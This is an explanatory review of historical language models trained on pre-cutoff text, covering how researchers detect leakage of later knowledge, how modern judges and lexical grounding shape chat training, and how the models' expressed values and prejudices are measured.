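Liu had a harder task with Lüshi-1840, because the digital collections of old Chinese books don't record when each book was written. At first Liu used a program that assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. The program matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting corpus contained very little from after 1644, but it included scattered material from the twentieth century.

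Liu gave the model the names of the Qing dynasty's reigns in order, ending with the one current in 1840. The model's most probable next character was the first character of the following reign, which began in 1851, and this showed that later knowledge had leaked in. Liu then had a modern language model classify 9,643 of the books from their titles, categories and opening characters, and deleted paragraphs with signs of later writing. In the model trained on the new corpus, the same character ranked 203rd.

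Liu's main test uses the *Qingshi gao*, a draft history of the Qing that scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927. It covers events year by year from before the cutoff to long after it, in much the same style throughout. Differences in wording between old and recent events are therefore less of a problem than in the Wikipedia test.

For each paragraph, Liu measured how many bits per character Lüshi-1840 needed and divided this by the figure for a modern Chinese model, Qwen2.5-7B. The ratio was 0.96 for paragraphs about events up to 1820 and 1.33 for those about events after 1840, an increase of 38%. When Liu replaced Lüshi-1840 with each of four other modern models, the ratio changed by 1% or less between the two periods.

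But models trained mostly on older text also did worse on the later events, even when their text didn't stop at 1840. Their increases were between 9% and 20%. A rising curve therefore shows that a model has read more about earlier events than later ones, but it doesn't show that the model has a clean cutoff.

To separate the two, Liu trained small models of the same design on different versions of the corpus. One version stopped at 1840, and another added later court records and some books from after 1840. The additions made up only 2.7% of the text, but they cut the increase from 33% to 16%. The two models performed almost identically on every decade up to the 1810s and diverged from the 1820s, when the added records begin. This is the strongest evidence in any of these studies that results on such a test depend on what is in the corpus, because the two models were otherwise almost the same.

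The test also showed that Lüshi-1840's training text becomes sparser before 1840. Its performance already declined on events of the 1820s. The court chronicles that make up much of its Qing text stop in 1820, because the chronicles of the next reign weren't finished until 1856. The cutoff in a model's name is the latest date its makers meant to allow, but the model's usable knowledge may end much earlier.

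Liu's courtesy-name test was less useful. Lüshi-1840 was right 82% of the time on people who died before 1800 and 35% of the time on people born in 1840 or later. The drop suggests a cutoff, but the test would have missed the later court records entirely. Those records seldom give courtesy names, so the small model trained with them did no better on the later-born people than the one trained without them. Liu also concludes that none of the tests on the model would reveal the late books and notes found by searching the corpus.

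### Attitudes have no date

The same limitation matters most for expressed values. All these tests look for things that can be dated, such as events, reigns, names or new words. Suppose a catalogue misdates a 1925 magazine essay to 1905, and the essay argues that a teacher should keep her post after she marries. If it mentions no year, war or new invention, a filter based on modern words would miss it, and questions about historical events would not reveal it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that social values from after 1913 may have leaked into TypewriterLM, and that this is hard to detect because someone has to elicit particular answers and judge them.

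Even in principle, it is hard to tell from a model's opinions whether later knowledge has leaked in. A model whose text stops at 1913 can't describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so one correct description proves a leak. But a modern-sounding answer about working wives could come from genuine period text, since John Stuart Mill was arguing for the legal equality of wives in 1869. Leakage would only make such answers more common, and nobody knows exactly how common they should be without it.

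Leaks sometimes carry both facts and attitudes. Luo and colleagues suspect that TypewriterLM learned about the Civil Rights Act from a passage that credits Martin Luther King and his movement with bringing it about. A model that learns the date from this passage also learns a little about how later Americans spoke about race. Deleting every passage that mentions 1964 would remove the evidence of the leak, but might leave other pages from the same volume in the training data.

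The amount of leaked text is probably small. Kocur estimates that later text from the clean, transcribed source makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the Polish corpus, though this doesn't include late scans that the filter missed. Such a small share seems unlikely to change a model's usual answer about married women's work, which period writers discussed at length. The risk is greater for subjects they avoided in print, such as love between men, where a handful of late books could make up much of the training text on the subject.

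Later text would also tend to pull a model towards later views, so leakage is unlikely to explain a harsh answer on working wives. An unexpectedly tolerant answer needs checking against the training text, where that is public.

Researchers could adapt Liu's paired models into a more direct test. They would train one model with the suspect documents and another without them, then compare many answers from each on women, race or religion. Liu's small models took about four hours each to train on one processor, so a pair that size would need little computing time. But answers from such small models may not be coherent enough to express a position, and training a pair the size of talkie would take far more computing.

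## How is such a model taught to converse without taking on present-day values?

Later text gets into the corpus by accident, but developers add new material deliberately during post-training. Someone in the present then has to decide what a good answer looks like.

Suppose one of the example questions is whether a married woman should take paid work. A present-day annotator, or a commercial model doing the same job, would probably write that this is for the couple to decide, then list some considerations. The answer needn't mention anything that happened after 1913, so a filter for later facts would miss it. But a historical model trained on thousands of such answers would learn their even-handed tone and, on many subjects, their verdicts, along with the format. Luo and colleagues argue that asking a modern model to write in an old style doesn't solve this, because modern habits of language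 remain.

Developers also have little period conversation to copy. On Hacker News, a discussion site, a commenter who used to teach nineteenth-century history pointed out that even good transcripts of speech from the time tend to come from courts and parliaments. Almost all everyday talk went unrecorded. Nobody in 1913 talked with a machine that would answer any question, so developers have to base a historical chatbot's manner on something else.

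### Talkie: old manuals and a modern judge

For talkie, Levine and colleagues began with old books that have a regular structure, such as etiquette and letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and collections of fables. One was *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette*, from 1859. In such a book, a heading on how to decline an invitation can become a request, and the sample letter under it can become the reply. The team generated pairs like this and fine-tuned the base model on them.

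A model can learn from reference books to answer a self-contained question, but the books have few examples of summarising a document or keeping track of a long conversation. The team therefore generated artificial prompts for these tasks and trained talkie on them with online direct preference optimisation (online DPO).

In preference training, the model writes at least two answers to the same prompt and a judge picks the better one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Some methods first train a separate model to predict the judge's choices, but DPO uses the choices directly. If the judge prefers answer A to answer B, the algorithm tries to reduce this quantity:

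loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln(p(A) ÷ p₀(A)) − ln(p(B) ÷ p₀(B)) ] )

Here p is the probability the model in training gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability from a reference copy, usually the model before this stage. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the copy. At the start p and p₀ are equal, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the term in brackets becomes ln 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63.

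"Online" means that the judge compares answers the model generates as it changes during training, rather than a fixed set collected beforehand.

Talkie's judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic. On prompts kept out of training, its average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Since the same model guided the training and gave the ratings, part of the rise may reflect this judge's particular preferences.

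At this stage, Sonnet only chose among answers that talkie had produced and wrote none for talkie to copy. Its choices can still change how often talkie expresses each opinion. Suppose talkie answers with a flat "no" nine times out of ten when asked whether wives should work, and weighs both sides the tenth time. If Sonnet rates the balanced answer higher because it seems more complete, training will make that answer more frequent, even though both answers reflect arguments from old books.

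In the last stage, the team fine-tuned talkie on artificial conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6, a larger Anthropic model, after discarding the poorer ones. This seems to conflict with the announcement's claim that talkie learned to converse without "modern chat transcripts or instruction-tuning data", since a modern model supplied one side of every conversation. Developers often train a model only on its own side, which would limit Opus's influence to choosing topics and steering the conversation. The team doesn't specify in the announcement whether it did this.

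Levine and colleagues concede that feedback from a modern model "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". After this training, the earlier version with 7 billion parameters was "speaking in listicles", the numbered lists common in web articles. A shift in values, such as approving of working wives somewhat more often, would be much harder to notice than a numbered list.

The team hopes to use its own historical base models as judges. That would remove the modern judge, but a base model only continues text, so someone today would still have to write a prompt that gets a usable verdict from it.

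The programmer Simon Willison has long been interested in what he calls "vegan" models, those trained only on licensed or out-of-copyright text. He thinks talkie's base model qualifies but the chat version doesn't entirely, because its developers used modern models to help tune it. Mr. Chatterbox, the small Victorian model, has the same problem because its maker also used modern models to create practice conversations.

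Willison also asked talkie to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, an image format. It replied that such an SVG "was generated in 1860" and added that pelicans sometimes fish on horseback on the banks of the Rhine. The reply reads like a reference book entry, so training with a modern judge evidently left much of the old style intact.

### TypewriterLM: answers made of old words

Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern wording out of the answers altogether. They built each answer from a passage in a pre-1913 document. A program then accepted the answer only if every word in it appeared either in that passage or on a short list of function words, such as "the", "thou", pronouns and auxiliary verbs. Any number in the answer also had to appear in the passage. They call this lexical grounding.

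If an invented passage read "The wife who labours in the mill must leave her infant to the care of strangers," the answer "She must leave her infant to strangers" would pass. "Working mothers need childcare" would fail, because none of its words is in the passage or likely to be on the list. The program makes small allowances for grammar and scanning errors, such as accepting a changed word ending or rejoining a word split by a page break.

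The rule restricts an answer's vocabulary much more than its meaning. If a passage says "it is not right that a wife should earn wages", an answer that drops the "not" still passes. An answer could also keep a writer's passing concession and leave out the conclusion. So whoever or whatever drafts the answers has some influence over the opinions in them, and the paper doesn't identify the drafter. The rule also doesn't protect against misdated sources, because the program would treat the words of a misdated 1960s volume as old.

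The first training set has 1,000 question-and-answer pairs. A modern language model ranked candidate answers by quality and by whether they made sense on their own, and the team kept the best. Claude Opus then wrote questions to fit the answers, and human reviewers checked for historical coherence and for knowledge from later periods. The set is small partly so that people could review it in detail, and partly because earlier research on modern models had found that a few carefully chosen examples can be enough.

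The team also added 30 longer dialogues. Half come from old texts already in dialogue form, including catechisms (religious doctrine taught through questions and answers) and exchanges from Lucian and Dickens. The other half come from debates in Parliament between 1853 and 1864, with the original speeches as the chatbot's replies.

A thousand pairs cover few subjects, and writing many more the same way would have meant using Claude for every question. Luo and colleagues instead used the 1,000 pairs to train their own base model to write a question for a given answer. They ran it on a large stock of answers that had passed the word check, then used a modern model to remove pairs that didn't make sense, which left 287,860. An awkward question does limited harm because the answer still consists of old words.

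The team then used LoRA to train two chat versions of TypewriterLM, one on each set. LoRA leaves most of a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a smaller number, here about 6% of the total.

Modern models therefore still helped make both sets. They ranked or filtered the pairs, and Claude wrote the questions in the small set. The questions in the large set came from a historical model that had learned what a question looks like from Claude's examples. A question can carry assumptions. "What are the arguments for and against wives working?" presents the matter as open to debate, and a chatbot trained on many questions like that may learn to expect such questions.

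### Ranke-4B: a stated aim and few details

Göttlich and colleagues, who made Ranke-4B, are the most explicit about values. In their repository, they describe building chatbots while "minimizing interference with the normative judgments acquired during pretraining", an approach they call "uncontaminated bootstrapping".

Göttlich and colleagues' method is less clear. They point readers to the repository for details, and a Hacker News commenter who linked to its notes summed up the chat training as "Basically using GPT-5 and being careful", referring to OpenAI's leading model in 2025. One line from an anonymous reader is weak evidence, but it seems to conflict with the team's own post on the project, where they write that they pretrain and fine-tune their models only on texts from before the cutoff.

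Both descriptions could be accurate. According to another commenter, the team trained the 1913 model on text up to 1900, then on text from 1900 to 1913. If "fine-tune" in the post refers to that second step, GPT-5 could still have helped with the chat training afterwards. The amount of modern influence would depend on what GPT-5 did. If it wrote the answers, they could reflect its judgments. If it only wrote questions or sorted period passages, Ranke-4B would be closer to TypewriterLM.

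One commenter worried about "subliminal learning", an effect Anthropic described in 2025 in which a model trained on another model's output picks up traits that the output doesn't openly contain. In those experiments the effect depended on both models starting from the same base model, so GPT-5 seems unlikely to pass on traits this way to a model trained from scratch. A bigger concern is that the model can copy the tone and opinions in the answers it is trained on.

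Commenters also disagreed about the project's published sample answers. The former history teacher thought they "definitely sound like a Victorian-era writer", while another reader found them tame compared with common opinions of the period. Tame answers could result from GPT-5 softening them or from a corpus of respectable books and newspapers. Telling these causes apart would require comparing the chat model with its base model, and neither seems to be public.

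### What each method lets in, and what it costs

| | talkie | TypewriterLM | Ranke-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the answers come from | reference books, then talkie's own replies | words of pre-1913 passages | unclear |
| Where the questions come from | the same books, artificial prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus for 1,000 pairs, its own base model for 287,860 | unclear |
| What a modern model selects | which of talkie's replies to reinforce | which pairs go into the training set | unclear |

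Talkie's method probably introduces more present-day values than TypewriterLM's. Both use a modern judge, but TypewriterLM's judge chose from a fixed stock of answers made of old words. Talkie's judge repeatedly compared new answers as the model changed, so even the judge's slight bias toward balanced or cautious answers could build up during training. It is unclear how Ranke-4B compares with either.

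TypewriterLM's stricter rule seems to make it somewhat less capable. Luo and colleagues compared its chat versions with GPT-1900, whose post-training used answers that a modern model had written freely. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged their answers to 376 general requests suited to a historical model. It chose the TypewriterLM version trained on the small set over GPT-1900 46.5% of the time, and the version trained on the large set 42.0% of the time. With 376 requests, the first result could easily occur between evenly matched models, but the second probably reflects a real disadvantage.

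Luo and colleagues describe both versions as competitive. But we would expect TypewriterLM to win, because it has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900 and its base model did better on all three multiple-choice tests. The restriction on vocabulary may have made its answers less useful. Or a modern judge may rate modern-sounding answers higher, in which case the comparison penalises TypewriterLM for avoiding modern language, as its makers intended.

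A separate test used 263 prompts with instructions that a program can check without a judge. The researchers scored it four ways, counting whole prompts or single instructions and matching strictly or loosely. The large-set version did not differ significantly from talkie on three of the four scores, while the small-set version was significantly worse on all four. With so few prompts, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the models are equally good, but the large-set version, trained almost entirely on old answers, at least came close to talkie, a larger model trained with a modern judge.

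On the quiz about historical events, chat training raised TypewriterLM's strict score from 0.9% to 6.2% with the large set and to 3.6% with the small one. Talkie gained far more, but it is also larger and was trained on more text, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from post-training. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same base model, which neither team reports doing.

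Some of TypewriterLM's answers are poor. When asked what a wheel is, the small-set version described a disk "revolved by a locomotive". It defined "matches" as the act of matching, although people had used matches to light fires for most of the nineteenth century.

The team kept its post-training light to limit drift from the base model's historical language, but training on the small set still changed the model substantially. On a test of how well a model predicts modern descriptions of events from before its cutoff, the small-set version worsened from 1.24 bits per byte to 1.96, while the large-set version barely changed, at 1.23. The likely reason is repetition, since training passed over the small set fifteen times and the large set only once. Talkie's score worsened from 1.14 to 1.32. The test doesn't measure whether any of the models' opinions changed.

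### Whether the values stay in period

Luo and colleagues give a good argument that lexical grounding should preserve more of a period's outlook than a modern judge would, but they don't test it. Their quiz on later events can't distinguish careful post-training from careless post-training. GPT-1900 learned from unrestricted modern answers, yet it recalled only 0.2% of later events on the relaxed score, while the large-set version of TypewriterLM recalled 0.6% despite its precautions.

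A more direct test would be to ask a model the same value questions before and after post-training. Because a base model may ignore a direct question, researchers could give both versions an unfinished sentence to complete, as Yakura and colleagues did with the poll question on working wives. If opinions from pretraining are hard to shift, the answers should stay much the same. Talkie and TypewriterLM are available in base and chat versions, so outsiders could run this test. Comparing talkie's chat version with a modern equivalent would be harder, because talkie-lm's model page, *talkie 13b*, offers the matched modern model only as a base model.

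Researchers can also skip post-training and use the base model. One Hacker News commenter suggested opening the prompt with a line such as "Correspondence between a gentleman and a knowledgeable historian", so that an answer is the natural continuation. This avoids modern judges, but the researcher still chooses the frame, and a prompt framed as a gentleman's letters will produce a gentleman's opinions.

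Developers may deliberately give future chat versions some present-day values. Luo and colleagues plan to add safety warnings and guardrails to later public releases, because offensive output from a more capable model could do more harm. Göttlich and colleagues intend instead to control access, offering their models to researchers for scholarly use. Guardrails trained into a model could change its answers on race, women and empire, the answers historians most want to study, while a filter that only blocks finished answers leaves the model unchanged.

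## What values do the models express?

In 2026, Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's answers to moral questions with those of GPT-5.5, a commercial OpenAI model from the same year. Talkie's usual verdict was the opposite of GPT-5.5's on ten of the twelve questions. This comparison appears to be the most systematic evidence so far on the values that a historical language model expresses. The questions concerned married women's paid work, women in high political office, contraception, abortion, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, employing an openly homosexual teacher, interracial marriage, the death penalty, euthanasia, the physical punishment of children and police permits for buying a gun.

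The comparison was a by-product of an experiment on how people today see the past, in which participants predicted each model's answers. The team chose which questions to ask and which answers to keep with that experiment in mind.

### From a poll question to an unfinished sentence

The team started with about 420 old survey questions, many of them from Gallup polls first run between 1935 and 1969. It added 44 shortlisted questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey whose relevant questions begin in 1972.

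Many of these questions were unsuitable because they asked about facts, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer, or behaviour, such as whether someone went to church last week. Another question asked about a 1954 Supreme Court decision, which came too late for a model with a 1930 cutoff, so the team rewrote it to ask about teaching children of different races in the same schools. Two researchers then rated each remaining question for moral content and for whether it suited a model of that date. This left 41 questions, of which the team used eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey.

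The 1936 Gallup question on working wives went through these steps:

1. The researchers kept the act and dropped the question. Their unfinished sentence, or stem, describes a married woman "taking a paying job" when her husband can already support the household, and it breaks off after "is". It contains no word like "approve" or "wrong", so the verdict has to come from the model.
2. They tried several versions of each stem on talkie. One version of the working wives stem made the model continue with a verb, as if the sentence were about to describe what the woman was doing. An early stem on abortion failed because talkie's completions treated ending a pregnancy as giving birth.
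3. They asked for a one-word judgment to complete the sentence.
4. They inserted that word, added "The reason is that" and asked for a reason of at most twelve words. The participants saw the word "because" instead, but with "because" talkie tended to repeat its verdict as the reason.
5. They drew 25 answers at random from the model, plus one in which it always chose the most probable next token.

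The model's position on each item was the one that most of its 25 verdicts supported. For example, if 16 of talkie's verdicts were against working wives and 9 were in favour (invented figures), the item would count as "against", just as it would if all 25 were against. The team marked two items, euthanasia and the physical punishment of children, as two-sided because the answers were divided between the two positions.

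Twenty-five sampled responses are enough to identify a strong tendency but not a weak one. If a model gives a negative verdict 60% of the time, about 15% of sets of 25 will still have a positive majority. So on a closely divided item, running the test again could change the model's apparent position.

### What talkie wrote

The reasons almost never repeated, so the team read through the answers and chose one for each item. They favoured answers that took the majority position and that a participant today could understand and might be able to guess. They didn't edit the text, but the chosen answers are probably clearer than talkie's average answer.

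On the death penalty for murder, the chosen answer was "justifiable", because the crime is "so dreadful that it cannot be too severely punished". On striking a child who misbehaves, the chosen answer was "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse". But talkie gave answers on both sides of the second question, so this answer alone makes its output look more uniform than it is.

The answer about marriage between a man and a woman of different races was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Taken literally, this predicts how such marriages turn out, although the team had excluded survey questions that asked for predictions. It also reads like polite disapproval, and a writer of the 1920s may well have meant it that way. Someone has to decide whether "unsuccessful" counts as a moral verdict, which wouldn't be necessary if a poll respondent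 had been made to choose between "approve" and "disapprove".

Of GPT-5.5's first 300 answers, 94 were comments on the question that didn't take a side. The researchers therefore restricted it to a positive or a negative verdict, which they didn't do with talkie. They also varied its wording, because it kept repeating the same verdict word for each item.

Forcing a choice makes the two models easier to compare, but it hides one of the clearer differences between them. GPT-5.5 often declines to judge whether a wife should work, and declining expresses a view about how to treat moral disagreement. The "opposite sides" result leaves this out because it compares talkie's usual verdict with the one GPT-5.5 gave when it had to choose.

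The participants also talked freely with the models, and the results were less clear-cut. Those who used talkie often asked it about women's rights, race, homosexuality and religion. Many pointed out that it endorsed equality in general terms but then made unequal judgments about particular groups. One researcher read all the final conversations and grouped them by subject, and no second reader checked the grouping, so this is only an impression.

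Books and newspapers from before 1931 contain much praise for equality and many arguments for excluding particular people from it, sometimes by the same writer. A researcher who asked talkie only about equality in the abstract could therefore conclude that it had quite modern views.

### How much ten out of twelve means

The twelve questions aren't a representative sample of moral questions. From the General Social Survey, the team took the question in each subject category on which public opinion had moved most. Most of the Gallup questions it used concern subjects that people have argued about ever since. A model trained on old text and one trained on recent text should answer such questions differently if they reflect their sources at all.

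Yakura and colleagues say their question set samples contested positions, not moral topics in general. The 83% disagreement between talkie and GPT-5.5 therefore shows that the test usually found a gap between old and new attitudes where we would expect one, not that the models disagree on 83% of all moral questions. They might have agreed on nearly every question in a list about keeping promises, stealing from a neighbour or looking after elderly parents.

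The team also dropped stems that talkie completed with a description instead of a judgment. For instance, it was likely to complete a sentence about how much a government spends on some purpose with a word like "large". Dropping these stems was sensible for a guessing game, but it removed subjects on which talkie doesn't readily produce a judgment, so the model looks more opinionated in this test than it may be in general.

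The paper also leaves unclear which version of talkie gave the answers. One appendix refers to the "instruction-tuned" talkie system that the participants used, but the next states that the historical model "has no instruction tuning and cannot be instructed". The behavior described in the second appendix sounds like the base model's. When the researchers told the model to avoid circular reasoning, its answers repeated words from the instruction and were still circular. Perhaps the base model wrote the twelve answers and the chat version held the conversations, but the paper doesn't say so.

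The chat version was trained with a present-day model judging its answers, so if the twelve answers came from that version, the base model's answers might differ more from GPT-5.5's.

Talkie and GPT-5.5 also differ in size, style and training, so this comparison alone can't show that the date of their training text explains the difference between them.

### The check against old polls

For each of the eight Gallup items, Yakura and colleagues also compared talkie's majority answer with the majority answer in the oldest poll they could find. The two matched on five items.

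One of the three mismatches was on abortion, which the researchers consider a poor comparison. The 1962 poll question was about a particular case, while the stem was about abortion in general. Without the abortion item, talkie matched on five of the remaining seven.

This is weak evidence that talkie reflects public opinion, because eight items are too few to distinguish a fairly good match from luck. Coin tosses would match at least five of eight items 36% of the time, and at least five of seven 23% of the time.

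The three mismatches don't show that talkie misrepresents its period either. Gallup began polling only in 1935, and its questions in this set date from 1936 to 1969. If most Americans changed their minds about something between 1930 and the 1960s, the answers of a model that accurately reflected 1930 should differ from the later poll. Gallup also surveyed a cross-section of Americans, including people who had never published anything, while talkie's training text comes from people whose writing was published in English.

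The researchers accept most of this. They treat the agreement as evidence about the model's "voice", not as a test of how well it matches the opinion of its own time. They also say they didn't use the poll results to choose the items or answers, which would have made the check circular.

Comparing proportions would be a stronger check, though the poll and the model measure different things. If 80% of respondents disapproved of working wives in 1936, one could ask whether talkie's verdicts were also lopsided or close to even. But 80% of respondents is a share of people, while 20 of 25 draws is a share of one model's completions of a sentence. If nearly everyone in a period mildly disapproved and a few people wrote passionately in favour, disapproval could be high in the poll and much lower in the model.

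### Prejudice in the Polish models

The most disturbing samples published in these sources come from Kocur's Polish models. Kocur gave two of them the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia", in the spelling of the time. Galicia was then a province of Austria-Hungary.

The 107-million-parameter model continued with a stock figure of the antisemitic press, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The 349-million-parameter model wrote in the calm tone of a population study, but its statistics were nonsense. It put the number of foreign Jews in Galicia at about 700,000 and, a few lines later, the number of all Jews in the province at 82,000.

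These two samples can't show that the models are antisemitic in general or that the larger one is more moderate. "The Jewish question" was a phrase from political argument, so almost any model that has learned how such articles went is likely to continue it with hostile prose. As Kocur points out, the prompt names the topic, so the result shows only that a user can draw this kind of writing out of the model. One sample from each model also doesn't show how they usually differ.

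Given the opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote that a lieutenant-colonel's widow had given birth to a son in London. It then wrote about an exhibition on Napoleon in Egypt and a meeting of millers. This is also a single sample, and a reader who saw only this one would think the model harmless.

To find out how often prejudice appears when the prompt doesn't invite it, Kocur generated 2,577 continuations from the larger model. The prompts came from documents that the models had not trained on and that didn't mention any national, ethnic or religious group. A program found words for such groups in 320 of the continuations, or 12.4%. The smaller model's rate was about the same, at 12.8%.

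A passage can mention a group without expressing prejudice, as a sentence about a French exhibition would. Kocur therefore wrote down a definition of prejudice and read 32 of the larger model's 320 passages, in random order and without marking the charged words. Three of the 32 met the definition.

If the same proportion held for the rest, about 30 of the 2,577 continuations (1.2%) would be prejudiced. This estimate is based on only three cases, so allowing for chance, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3%.

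These models readily produce antisemitic text on request, but it seems to be uncommon in their ordinary output. The samples alone would have shown only the first point.

The count has no baseline, however, so it doesn't show how prejudiced the model is compared with the newspapers it was trained on. The documents behind the prompts can't serve as one, because Kocur picked them for mentioning no groups. A baseline would require applying the same definition to an ordinary sample of the corpus. The search also covered only national, ethnic and religious groups, so it doesn't measure how often the models belittle women, although Kocur notes that this was common in the Polish press of the period.

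Standard tests of bias in language models are little help here because they use present-day stereotypes and language, which are absent from the training data of a model that writes only in old Polish. A low score could mean that the model lacks the prejudice or that it can't interpret the sentence.

### When modern models do the judging

One person read 32 passages, but reading thousands would take far longer. Kocur tried giving the work to five modern language models, using 301 passages that an earlier version of the search had found. Each model received a written definition of prejudice.

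The strictest judge model labeled 39.9% of the passages (about 120) as prejudiced, while the most lenient labeled 6.3% of the same passages (about 19) that way.

Kocur also revised the definition between two runs so that judges wouldn't mark passages as unclear just because the text broke off. Among the four judges who saw the revision, "unclear" verdicts fell from 101 to 27, but the rate at which each found prejudice changed by no more than 1.7 percentage points. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the judges' different thresholds for what counts as prejudice in a century-old newspaper, not simply from careless instructions.

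Agreement between the judges and the human reader was also poor. On the 27 passages that both scored, Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.07 to 0.47. The reader found only three of these passages prejudiced, so changing a single verdict would shift kappa by more than a tenth. We therefore can't say which judge was best, or even whether the human reader was right.

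This is a problem for anyone measuring old values at scale. A team could defensibly report that either 6% or 40% of a model's passages are prejudiced, depending on which judge it chose. Yakura and colleagues also used a modern judge, but for the easier task of scoring how close a participant's guess came to a model's answer. They first tested their scoring rules with three human raters.

### Maps of words

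Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TIMECAPSULE*, looked for values inside a model without asking it for opinions. They used the largest TimeCapsuleLLM model.

A language model stores each token as a list of hundreds of numbers. During training, tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to end up with similar lists. Researchers can treat these numbers as coordinates and measure which words lie close together. Grigorian and Yaghoobian plotted fifty words connected with civilisation and empire using t-SNE, a method that places the points on a flat page while trying to keep close neighbours together.

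On the resulting map, "progress" is near "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary". On a second map, made from a BERT model trained on modern text, it is near "improvement", "invention" and "machine".

The contrast fits what we know about the training text. More than a third of the documents are parliamentary or legal, and India comes up almost as often as France. Debates about governing India would naturally mention "progress" and "empire" together. The text also has nearly five masculine pronouns for every feminine one.

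A map like this shows that subjects were discussed together in print, not that writers approved of the connection. A speech in favour of conquest as the road to progress would move the two words closer together on the map, and so would a pamphlet that denounced anyone who confused them. The map is therefore not enough to support the researchers' description of an "ideological reflex" that equates advancement with imperial rule.

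The method also adds some uncertainty. A t-SNE map can change with its settings, and the distances between separate clusters often mean little. The researchers chose the fifty words, so "progress" could only appear near words on their list. TimeCapsuleLLM and BERT also differ in design as well as training text, so part of the contrast may come from their designs rather than the nineteenth-century text.

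They also measured such associations by drawing a line between "nature" and "factory" in each model and finding where "time" fell along it. Its score towards "factory" was 14.15 in the Victorian model and 6.67 in BERT. They conclude that the association was 2.1 times as strong in the Victorian model, and they report a similar shift of "value" away from "virtue" and towards "commerce". These ratios are hard to interpret because the two models may not store words on the same numerical scale. If all the distances in one model are twice as large, its scores will be twice as high even if the association is no stronger.

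Testing whole sentences would come closer to measuring expressed values. A researcher could write pairs of sentences that differ only in the verdict, such as "the conquest of that province was a blessing to its people" and the same sentence with "curse", and see which version the model assigns a higher probability. With enough pairs, and controls for how common each word is, this would measure whether the training text leans towards praise or blame.

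In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) examined the internals of a much smaller model more closely. They trained it from scratch on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, the Brontë sisters and George Eliot, a total of only 7.6 million tokens. They chose these novelists because marriage, money, class and duty are recurring themes in all the books.

Mahran and Simbeck then used sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-describe a model's internal activity as a large set of units, ideally each standing for something recognisable. Only a few units are active at any moment. They fed the model 665 short prompts labelled with eleven concepts, such as "marriage", "wealth" and "scandal", and looked for units that responded more often when a given concept was present. They found four such units in the first layer and 147 in the seventh. Across all eight layers there were 523 such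 units, 74 of which were best at picking out men.

Most of these units were weak detectors, though a few were much stronger. The clearest patterns concerned gender and family, as one might expect from novels about courtship and inheritance. But a unit that responds to both marriage and wealth would show only that the novels connect the two, not whether the model would generate text endorsing marriage for money.

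Asking a model this small directly about its values would not help much either. In one sample, a character says "you must not go to church, you know" and then hopes that the other person won't be able to stay with her. The style fits the period, but we can't infer a view about churchgoing from it.

### What the makers say about their own models

Some statements about a model's values are based on knowledge of its sources rather than tests of its output. Liu warns that Lüshi-1840 "reproduces the outlook of its sources", including views on gender, ethnicity and social rank that are offensive today. Liu didn't measure these views, but the warning is reasonable because the model very likely learned some of the old books' assumptions about wives or foreign peoples.

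It isn't obvious how to measure the Chinese model's values. Translating the stems that worked for talkie wouldn't be enough, because a question about police permits for guns has no close equivalent in the China of 1840. There are also no opinion polls to check the answers against. The model was trained on text from many centuries, so its answer on whether a widow may remarry could come from a commentary written long before 1840. A researcher would have to write new questions with help from people who know the literature, then compare the answers with dated texts from the last decades of the training data.

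## Could a modern model asked to play the period do as well?

Training a historical model takes a huge amount of old text and still produces a weak model. A researcher who wants to know how someone in 1913 might have answered a question about working wives could instead ask a leading commercial model to play the part. Yakura and colleagues' comparison of talkie and GPT-5.5 on twelve moral questions doesn't show whether this would work, because they used GPT-5.5 as a present-day model and didn't ask it to answer as someone from 1930. Other researchers have tested modern models in period roles, but mostly on style, knowledge and forecasting.

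### Imitations against real prose

In 2025, Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-4o paragraphs from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it each book's year and asked it to continue them in the same style. GPT-1914, their small historical model, continued the same paragraphs. Since people are poor at dating short passages, the researchers trained another model to estimate when a passage was written.

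They then compared the estimated dates for each model's passages with those for real passages. Their measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 when two distributions are identical and rises as they become more different. GPT-1914 scored 0.006. GPT-4o scored 0.310, and the estimated dates for its passages peaked in the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples of period prose instead of one didn't help (0.350).

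Fine-tuning worked much better on this test. After training on about 2,000 passages and their continuations, the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002, about as well as GPT-1914. But the automated judge had only learned to estimate dates, probably from broad features of style, so it could miss modern ideas in old-fashioned wording.

The researchers therefore turned to human readers. They picked 250 period passages on subjects people now understand differently. One described beriberi, which writers then often blamed on a fungus and doctors now blame on a vitamin deficiency. Another, from 1913, imagined a colourful sunrise on the moon, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. The team wrote a question for each passage, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on most of the question-passage pairs and tested it on the rest.

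Three experts first judged whether single answers were plausible for 1914. They accepted 48% of the answers from the ordinary GPT-4o-mini, 64% from GPT-4o and 80% from the fine-tuned model. The experts found this difficult, partly because they had to decide how ethnocentric a writer of 1914 ought to sound. They also didn't rate the real passages, so it is hard to judge how good 80% is.

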